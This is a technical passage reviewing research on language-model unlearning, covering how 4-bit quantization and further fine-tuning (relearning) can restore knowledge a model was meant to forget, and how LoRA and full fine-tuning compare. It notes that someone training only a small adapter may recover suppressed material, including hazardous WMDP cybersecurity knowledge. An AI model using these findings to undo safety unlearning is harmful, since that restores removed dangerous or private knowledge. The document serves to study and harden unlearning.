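Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.16, so the step $\Delta$ is 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.00125 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.046 to 0.047, both values round to 0.04 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 0.04625 and 0.0475, so the weights still differ after rounding.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantizing an unlearned model to 4 bits can restore much of the knowledge it was meant to forget. NPO with a retain loss had lowered a model's score for reproducing the Harry Potter books word for word from 99.8 to 0.4. Quantizing the unlearned model to 8 bits raised the score only to 0.9, but quantizing it to 4 bits raised it to 66.0. Across the methods that tried to protect utility, 4-bit quantization increased the share of this knowledge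 that models retained from 21% to 83%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning uses low learning rates, so most weights change too little to round differently, and *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. But a weight close to a rounding boundary can round differently after a tiny change. In the example, moving a weight from 0.0495 to 0.0505 changes its 4-bit value from 0.04 to 0.06, which is 20 times the actual change. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, about one in 20 will cross, so the average change is still 0.001. Over millions of weights the errors largely cancel, so a small change to all of them should survive rounding.

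Yuan and Yuan (2026) make this argument in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* and trace much of the failure to a defect in the training software. Many unlearning programs store the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.046, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00024 apart. A training step of 0.00001 is less than half that gap, so the program rounds the weight back to its old value after every step.

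Only weights near zero can change, because the number format has finer steps there. At a learning rate of 0.00001, these are mostly weights within about 0.004 of zero. The 4-bit rounding in the example turns every value between −0.01 and 0.01 into zero, so it would erase all changes to these weights.

Yuan and Yuan found that this defect left 83% to 95% of the trained weights unchanged in two widely used programs, including the one behind Zhang and colleagues' results. They then changed only the rounding during training, so that each weight rounds up or down at random and is correct on average. In models whose training stopped at moderate forgetting of MUSE's news articles, 4-bit quantization raised the score for word-for-word reproduction from 9.1 to 34.0 with ordinary rounding, but only from 10.8 to 12.8 with random rounding.

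How much verbatim text quantization restores also depends on the type of quantization. Some common 4-bit methods restored very little even after training with the defect, while some very coarse methods restored part of the text after training without it.

### LoRA at 4 bits

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* that LoRA solves the rounding problem. They say that full fine-tuning spreads small changes over the whole model, while LoRA concentrates larger ones in a few directions. They used both methods to unlearn MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B. They merged the LoRA adapters into the model before quantizing it, so that LoRA's changes were rounded in the same way as those from full fine-tuning.

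In the results for the books, the first two scores measure how much of the text targeted for forgetting remains in the model, so lower scores mean more forgetting. Utility is the model's score on the retain set.

| Loss | Fine-tuning | Verbatim, 16-bit | Verbatim, 4-bit | Knowledge, 16-bit | Knowledge, 4-bit | Utility, 16-bit | Utility, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 99.7 | 94.8 | 47.1 | 36.4 | 69.6 | 51.1 |
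| Gradient difference | Full | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.3 | 28.8 | 68.7 | 53.8 |
| | LoRA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 61.9 | 53.2 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | Full | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 | 23.6 | 62.1 | 44.1 |
| | LoRA | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.2 | 50.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | Full | 54.6 | 41.2 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| | LoRA | 22.7 | 20.3 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| NPO with KL term | Full | 51.4 | 38.7 | 31.2 | 26.0 | 60.3 | 48.5 |
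| | LoRA | 16.8 | 17.0 | 26.5 | 24.3 | 41.8 | 42.0 |

In the table, quantizing the fully fine-tuned models to 4 bits lowered their verbatim and knowledge scores or left them at zero. If quantization had undone the forgetting, these scores would have risen. Some of the fall is general damage from rounding, which also lowered the original model's scores. With gradient difference, the fully fine-tuned model had 77% of the original model's knowledge score at 16 bits and 79% at 4 bits, so quantization restored almost nothing.

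On the news articles, quantization did restore some knowledge by this relative measure after both kinds of fine-tuning. With NPO and a KL term, the share rose from 72% to 85% after full fine-tuning and from 76% to 88% after LoRA.

LoRA's clearest advantage was that quantization reduced utility less after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. This held in all eight comparisons, four on the books and four on the news. With NPO and a retain loss on the books, utility fell by 1.6 points after LoRA and 9.9 after full fine-tuning. But LoRA's 4-bit utility was higher in only five of the eight comparisons, because LoRA sometimes started lower. LoRA also did not always forget more. With NPO and a retain loss on the news, the 4-bit verbatim score was 37.8 with LoRA and 23.9 with full fine-tuning.

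On the books, LoRA did best with gradient ascent and a KL term. It removed nearly all of the measured knowledge and reduced utility no more than full fine-tuning did, and the forgetting lasted when the model was quantized to 4 bits. MUSE's privacy score, ideally zero, was −5.9 after quantization, compared with −25.7 for full fine-tuning. Even here, the model forgot more than it would have through retraining, since Zhang and colleagues' retrained model still scored 28.9 on knowledge of the books.

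Abitante and colleagues' explanation also has a gap. A weight crosses a rounding boundary only if it moves far enough, and concentrating an update in a few directions does not make individual weights move farther. If two updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix have the same Frobenius norm, their typical change per weight is the same whether the rank is 16 or 4,096. The learning rate and the scale $\alpha/r$ do affect how far weights move. The LoRA runs used learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0007, well above the usual 0.00001 for full unlearning, but the paper does not report how much the weights changed.

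Large changes are possible without LoRA. Zhang and colleagues' own remedy trains only the existing modules with the largest forget gradients, at 5 to 20 times the usual learning rate. For the books, using NPO and a retain loss, the verbatim score was zero before and after 4-bit quantization, but utility was lower, at 43.2 after quantization instead of 53.2.

LoRA may also avoid the bfloat16 defect for a reason unrelated to rank. Its changes build up in the adapter, where $B$ starts at zero and bfloat16 can represent much smaller changes, and merging rounds the total only once. A total change of 0.001 moves a weight of 0.046 by about four bfloat16 values. If full fine-tuning made the same change in a hundred steps of 0.00001, rounding would erase every step. A fair test of LoRA would therefore compare it with full fine-tuning that stores its weights in higher precision and has an equally well-tuned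 learning rate.

### Relearning after unlearning

Further training can also bring back forgotten material (relearning), even when the new training data contains none of it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They made a model forget 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors, trained it further on harmless questions and answers, and checked whether it could again give the forgotten authors' full names.

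After further training, the unlearned models often produced the names again. Models retrained without data on the forgotten authors produced none of the names after the same further training, so the names cannot have come from the new data and must still have been in the unlearned models.

Yoon and colleagues found that similar sentence structure in the new data mattered more for relearning than a shared subject, which earlier researchers had thought was the main factor. Training on questions about other authors, worded like the forgotten questions, restored more names than training on differently worded questions about the forgotten authors. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers rather than the names, and training on similar phrasing undid that suppression.

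Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the forgetting much more durable. With enough unlearning steps, no names returned during the test. The model also needed fewer steps to forget and kept more utility. These improvements came from changing the data, without adding trainable parameters.

Yoon and colleagues unlearned with rank-8 LoRA in their main experiments and with full fine-tuning in others, and relearning worked on both kinds of model. They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for relearning, using models unlearned with full fine-tuning, and LoRA restored the names faster and more completely. Because this comparison included no models unlearned with LoRA, it does not show that forgetting done with LoRA is less durable.

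The comparison also favoured LoRA, because its learning rate was 50 times that of full relearning, when about ten times is usual. Still, the result shows that relearning can require few trainable parameters, so someone who can train only a small adapter may be able to restore what full fine-tuning suppressed.

Some methods are less fragile. *Unlearning That Lasts* trained several unlearned models further, either on unrelated data or on its retain set. The model unlearned with 400 steps of the paper's own method answered 3% of the forgotten questions correctly after either kind of training. The model unlearned with RMU, the closest competitor, answered 23% correctly.

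### Why the dominant directions recover first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also explains why unlearning mostly changes the few directions along which a model's activations vary most, and why relearning restores those directions first. The paper calls these directions dominant. They mostly carry features that many texts share, while the minor directions carry more of what is specific to each text.

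Unlearning adds up gradients from many texts. Gradients along shared directions reinforce one another, while those along text-specific directions tend to cancel, so unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions. Later training on related texts also adds up gradients along the dominant directions, and it reverses the change there first. Under a linear approximation of training, the share of the change along direction $k$ that relearning reverses after $T$ steps is about

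$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a positive constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, relearning will have reversed only about 2% of the change along the weaker direction by the time it has reversed 90% along the stronger one.

Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B fit this account. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions and much less along the minor ones. LoRA at ranks 8 to 64 gave the same pattern, which makes sense because a small adapter restricts how much of the gradient gets through but does not direct it away from what the texts have in common.

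The paper also tested the explanation by removing the 32 most dominant directions from an unlearning loss for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, so that training had to rely more on the others. After relearning, the model scored 31.6%, where guessing scores 25%. Removing 32 middle-ranked or 32 random directions instead let the model recover to about 37%, so the choice of directions affected how well the forgetting lasted. A training technique that favours solutions less sensitive to small weight changes also helped, bringing the score down to 28.5% without removing the dominant directions from the loss.

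*RepSelect*, from a different team, found much the same overlap in the weight updates. The top 50 directions of the forget texts' activations received 34% of a simulated relearning update, measured within the leading directions that the team analysed, and between 33% and 41% of the updates from ordinary unlearning methods. Only about 6% of the update from *RepSelect*'s own method falls in those 50 directions, and its forgetting survived relearning much better at the same level of damage to the model.

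This may be a disadvantage for small adapters. *RepSelect* reports that each minor direction carries only a weak signal about the forget set, but together they carry most of what is specific to it. Changing many weak directions could require a higher rank than blocking an answer does. If so, an adapter could be large enough to suppress knowledge but too small to make the forgetting last. Nobody has established this. The similar results from rank 8 to rank 64 show that a higher rank alone does not make ordinary unlearning change the minor directions.

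### A comparison at equal forgetting

No published study appears to compare relearning after LoRA unlearning with relearning after full-parameter unlearning when both models have forgotten the same amount. Yoon and colleagues show that both kinds of model can relearn, but not which kind's forgetting is more durable under that condition. The experiments at ranks 8 to 64 show which directions recover, but they don't measure how many answers return when models start from the same level of forgetting.

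Relearning comparisons should start from models that have forgotten equally, because a model that has barely forgotten something needs little training to recover it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compares two losses this way, using models that scored 23.6% and 23.9% on the cybersecurity questions after unlearning. Relearning raised the first to 38.9% and the second, trained without the dominant directions, to 32.6%. The same design would work for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, with the loss and the trained layers held fixed. The layers should match because *Mechanistic Unlearning* found that the location of the trainable parameters strongly affected relearning even when their number was the same.

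Theoretical arguments don't show whether forgetting should last longer after LoRA or after full fine-tuning. A second adapter of rank $r$ could in principle exactly undo a merged LoRA update of rank $r$, whereas exactly undoing a full update may take a full-rank change. But someone who wants to recover the forgotten answers doesn't need to restore the original weights exactly, and would have to find a suitable update by training in either case.

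Without such a comparison, we have no good basis for saying whether forgetting lasts longer with few trainable parameters or with all of them. A developer who plans to release an unlearned model has to test that model itself, after merging and quantization, against several kinds of further training. Applying the same training to a retrained model, if one exists, would show how much of any recovery comes from the new data.

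## How many trainable parameters other kinds of fine-tuning need

Researchers have more carefully measured how many trainable parameters are needed for ordinary fine-tuning than for unlearning. Training a few hundred parameters can achieve most of the improvement from full fine-tuning on some tasks, while training 640 million is not enough to match it on others. A common explanation is that an adapter needs enough capacity to hold the information in its training data. If this also applied to unlearning, small forget sets would need few trainable parameters and large ones would need more.

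### Learning code and mathematics

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they tried continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and instruction tuning on questions and answers (73 million tokens for code, 103 million for mathematics). They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on all seven matrices in each layer at ranks 16, 64 and 256 (0.6%, 2.4% and 9.5% of the parameters), and tuned the learning rate for both methods.

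These are the best scores on tests of programming and school mathematics:

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% |

With raw text, even rank 256 fell well short of full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with more data. With instructions, rank 256 was enough. Lower ranks did much worse on code, scoring 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four epochs, but rank 64 reached 62.4% on mathematics. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer than code to what the model saw in pretraining.

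LoRA also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, as measured by questions on common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the average score was 61.7% with rank-256 LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the two methods' scores were within a percentage point of each other.

A model that learns less usually forgets less, so Biderman and colleagues plotted retained ability against new skill. LoRA gave the better trade-off for code, and full fine-tuning generally did for mathematics. The better choice therefore depends on the task even in ordinary fine-tuning.

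Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank of the weight changes that full fine-tuning made during continued pretraining on code. Capturing 90% of a change's variance took 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and the required rank grew as training continued. This may explain why LoRA fell short, but it doesn't show that learning code requires such a high rank. Adding small random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread over many directions, so much of the measured rank may contribute little to the new skill. They acknowledge that low-rank solutions may exist even though full fine-tuning doesn't usually find them.

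### Unintended and deliberate forgetting

Forgetting is a side effect of learning to program in these experiments, but it is the goal of unlearning, where the side effect is damage to the model's other knowledge and abilities. The unlearning equivalent of "learns less and forgets less" is therefore that LoRA unlearns less and does less damage. Yuan and colleagues found this on TOFU, where LoRA forgot less whenever it kept more utility.

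LoRA tends to keep a model close to the original, which is useful when teaching it to program but may be a drawback in unlearning, because the original model was trained on the forget set. This tendency also helps explain why LoRA removes backdoors less well than full fine-tuning.

The tests of retention also differ. Common-sense questions have little to do with Python, but an unlearned model has to keep knowledge closely related to what it should forget, such as facts about other people. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment on real people, LoRA preserved less related abilities much better than this closely related knowledge.

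### Why LoRA usually preserves more

A low rank does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) finds that models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA still lose a substantial amount of earlier ability, and that penalising some changes to the adapter recovers about 4 percentage points.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the weight matrices' singular vectors, the main directions in which each matrix acts. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions closely resembled those of the original matrix. After LoRA, some strong directions, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, resembled none of the original ones.

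To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model that had learned mathematics with rank-256 LoRA, reducing these directions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered mathematics accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of their experiments, even when both had learned the new task equally well. The exceptions were at high learning rates, which produced many intruder dimensions and made LoRA forget more. LoRA also did worse when the researchers trained a model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter before starting the next. This could matter for a company that receives a series of deletion requests and merges an adapter after each.

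Weakening intruder dimensions might not repair an unlearned model. Shuttleworth and colleagues studied models that had learned new tasks. In an unlearned model, an intruder dimension might block the old answers, and weakening it could bring them back.

Part of LoRA's advantage comes from usually freezing the output head, the layer that turns a model's final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Full fine-tuning trains the whole head, which has 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained several models on new text, mostly Korean, and traced much of the forgetting to this layer.

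If $h$ is the final activation, $w_v$ is the row of the head for token $v$ and $y$ is the correct next token, the gradient of the prediction loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = \big(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v=y]\big)\,h.$$

A token that never appears in the new text always gets the gradient $p_v h$, so training keeps lowering its score. The gradient is tiny, but its direction is consistent, and Adam scales such gradients up to nearly full-sized steps. Training on Korean text therefore gradually makes English words less likely.

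Han and colleagues tested the head's role in LoRA by making it trainable alongside a rank-16 adapter. Loss on old text rose by 0.121 with the head frozen and by 2.820 with it trainable, about 23 times as much. In a second model, making the head trainable increased the rise in loss 16-fold. Changing one Adam setting for the head alone, so that tiny gradients no longer produced large steps, removed over 90% of this forgetting in both models.

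Low rank still contributes to LoRA's smaller rise in loss on old text. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, that loss rose by 0.355 with full fine-tuning, 0.188 with full fine-tuning and a frozen head, and 0.062 with LoRA. Freezing the head accounts for a little over half of the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA. LoRA also learned less Korean, which may explain some of the rest.

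Adam may cause a similar problem in gradient ascent by enlarging the small upward pushes on tokens that are absent from the forget set. This could help explain why fully fine-tuned models collapse into gibberish while LoRA models often don't. But Han and colleagues did not study unlearning, and most unlearning runs are much shorter than theirs. To isolate the effect of low rank, an experimenter would have to freeze the head in the full fine-tuning run too. Feng and colleagues used a similar control in face recognition, freezing the final layer for every method.

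### Learning rates and running out of capacity

Thinking Machines trained LoRA adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on large instruction and reasoning datasets, tuning the learning rate separately each time. High-rank LoRA reduced the loss as quickly as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept pace at first, but the lower the rank, the sooner it fell behind. An adapter that had run out of capacity kept learning, but less from each further step.

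Performance depended on where the adapters were placed as well as on the number of parameters. Adapters with 240 million parameters on the MLP matrices did better than adapters with 250 million on the attention matrices.

In a search over 14 models, LoRA's best learning rate was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues also found a ratio of about ten. The ratio may be about 15 for runs shorter than about 100 steps, though the evidence is preliminary. LoRA's best rate is higher partly because $B$ starts at zero, so changes to $A$ have almost no effect until $B$ has grown. Thinking Machines have no adequate explanation for the exact ratio. Their theoretical estimate, the model's hidden size divided by $2\alpha$, gives 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 at their setting of $\alpha = 32$.

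Many unlearning runs are that short, including those by Maini and colleagues on TOFU. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, which would correspond to roughly 0.00015 for LoRA.

LoRA's best learning rate hardly depends on rank when $\alpha$ is fixed. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one terms, each with the same expected first update, and LoRA divides this sum by $r$, which turns it into an average. Between ranks 4 and 512, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two. But researchers disagree about whether to fix $\alpha$. Biderman and colleagues found that at rank 256, setting $\alpha$ to 512 worked much better than setting it to 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines used 32 throughout and could not improve on it. A comparison of ranks can therefore depend on how the experimenter sets $\alpha$.

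### Reinforcement learning with very few parameters

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on mathematics problems, and rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. Hugging Face repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model, and rank-1 LoRA again matched full fine-tuning over 500 steps.

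Thinking Machines had expected this because of how little information the rewards contain. For a sampled answer $\tau$, a basic policy-gradient update is

$$G = a\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau),$$

where the advantage $a$ measures how much better the answer scored than the model's other attempts at the same problem. The gradient depends on the model and the text it wrote. Only $a$ depends on the reward, so the update can contain no more information about the reward than $a$ does. If answers are simply right or wrong, that is about one bit per answer, however long the answer is. Supervised training provides roughly one bit per token.

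Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold them.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which can train far fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They tuned the learning rate for each adapter size. On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% after reinforcement learning with 13 trainable parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. The first and last scores come from another paper, so differences in testing may affect the comparison.

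Their main result is less certain. They report that training 13 parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. But one of their tables lists the model's accuracy before this training as 88.2%, which would make the gain less than 4 points.

Supervised training with so few parameters was much less effective, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues argue that a model trained on written solutions has to learn their wording along with the useful method, while rewards distinguish what matters. They also suggest that the model could already do the mathematics and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

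These adapters hold far less information than the rewards could supply. The GSM8K runs generated about 90,000 answers, whose rewards could supply up to 90,000 bits at one bit per answer, while an adapter of 13 16-bit numbers holds at most 208 bits. One bit per answer is therefore an upper limit on what the model can learn from the rewards, not an estimate of how many parameters it needs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of adapter to prove guarantees about performance on new problems, which require updates that can be described in very few bits.

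The result has not held equally well for other models. Larger models needed fewer trainable parameters, but Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar size. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trainable parameters. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All of the tests were in mathematics.

### Small subnetworks and rounding

Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also seems to leave most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this training and found that 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, while supervised training changed at least 85%. When the researchers repeated two training runs with only the previously changed weights trainable, the resulting models were almost identical to the originals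 and performed at least as well.

Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same. Reinforcement learning uses low learning rates, so most steps are too small to change a bfloat16 value, as in many unlearning runs. Many programs also keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps can add up, so the bfloat16 values may change later.

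Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a measure better suited to this number format and found that reinforcement learning changed between 8% and 64% of the weights. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. They argue that rounding only partly explains the sparsity, because separate runs from the same model tended to change the same regions.

The number of weights that changed is therefore a poor estimate of how many must be trainable. Mukherjee and colleagues also had to train the full model first to find their subnetwork, so their choice of weights already used information about the solution.

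The measured changes had over 99% of the highest possible rank. An update to a large matrix can have full rank even if it changes only a few thousand scattered entries, just as a diagonal matrix can have full rank with nonzero entries only on its diagonal. The high rank is therefore compatible with the success of rank-1 LoRA, which shows that the model can learn the task without such an update.

Zhu and colleagues warn that an adapter designed for supervised training may not suit reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the strongest components of the original weights, did not clearly outperform ordinary LoRA and often made training unstable at higher learning rates. FILA starts an unlearning adapter in a similar way, after reweighting the weight matrix, so PiSSA's success in supervised training would be weak evidence for FILA.

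### Applying the capacity account to unlearning

Thinking Machines cites earlier work showing that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. If training supplies one bit per token of text, or one per answer in reinforcement learning, dividing the total bits by 2 gives a rough number of parameters for each task. The table converts this number into a LoRA rank on Llama-2-7B, assuming adapters on all seven matrices in each layer and 100 tokens for each TOFU question and answer.

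| Training data | Bits | Parameters needed | LoRA rank | Experimental result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1% forget set | 4,000 | 2,000 | Below 1 | Ranks below 2 untested in the TOFU sweeps above |
| TOFU, 10% forget set | 40,000 | 20,000 | Below 1 | Rank 32 beat rank 8 with ReGLU |
| Reinforcement learning, 320,000 answers | 320,000 | 160,000 | Below 1 | Rank 1 was enough, on Llama-3.1-8B |
| Code instructions | 73 million | 37 million | 15 | Rank 64 fell short and rank 256 was enough |
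| Mathematics instructions | 103 million | 52 million | 21 | Rank 64 came close |
| Code, raw text | 20 billion | 10 billion | More than the whole model | Rank 256 fell short |

The estimates get the broad pattern right but not the details. They predict that code instructions need a lower rank than mathematics instructions, but code instructions needed a higher one. The estimate is also too high for Morris and colleagues' reinforcement learning, where a few hundred parameters were nearly enough. Some error is unsurprising, because memorising a dataset takes more information than learning its general patterns, while 2 bits per parameter is a maximum that networks reach only after very long training.

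These errors hardly matter for TOFU, because a rank-1 adapter could hold about 5 million bits, while storing even all 4,000 questions and answers, including those to be retained, would take only 400,000 bits.

Existing TOFU experiments therefore cannot confirm that larger forget sets need more parameters. A proper test would use adapters with 10 to 100,000 parameters, tune the learning rate at each size, and find the smallest adapter that succeeds for each forget set of 40, 200 and 400 questions.

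The number of trainable parameters that unlearning needs may depend more on what the model should output instead than on the length of the forget set. Ordinary fine-tuning has a fixed target, but unlearning can aim for a refusal, a false answer or the answer a retrained model would give. Suppose a model can already distinguish TOFU's 200 authors and can already refuse questions. Specifying which 20 authors it should refuse to discuss takes only about 90 bits. Teaching it arbitrary false answers to the 400 questions about them, each chosen from 1,000 possibilities, takes about 4,000 bits. Neither figure depends on the length of the original answers.

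Thinking Machines could choose the learning rate and judge each adapter by how far the loss fell. But in gradient ascent the loss has no lower bound, and the most badly damaged model has the lowest loss. An adapter that matched full fine-tuning by this measure might only have collapsed as badly. The tenfold learning-rate gap was also found by minimising the loss, so it is only a starting point for unlearning.

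The capacity account also covers only the information that training adds, whereas unlearning must preserve other knowledge. Two forget sets of equal length can differ greatly in how closely they are connected to that knowledge. Facts about an invented author have little connection to a model's other knowledge, but knowledge of how a virus spreads can help someone make a weapon or treat patients. Removing only the dangerous part may take a more complicated change, so the two sets could need adapters of very different sizes.
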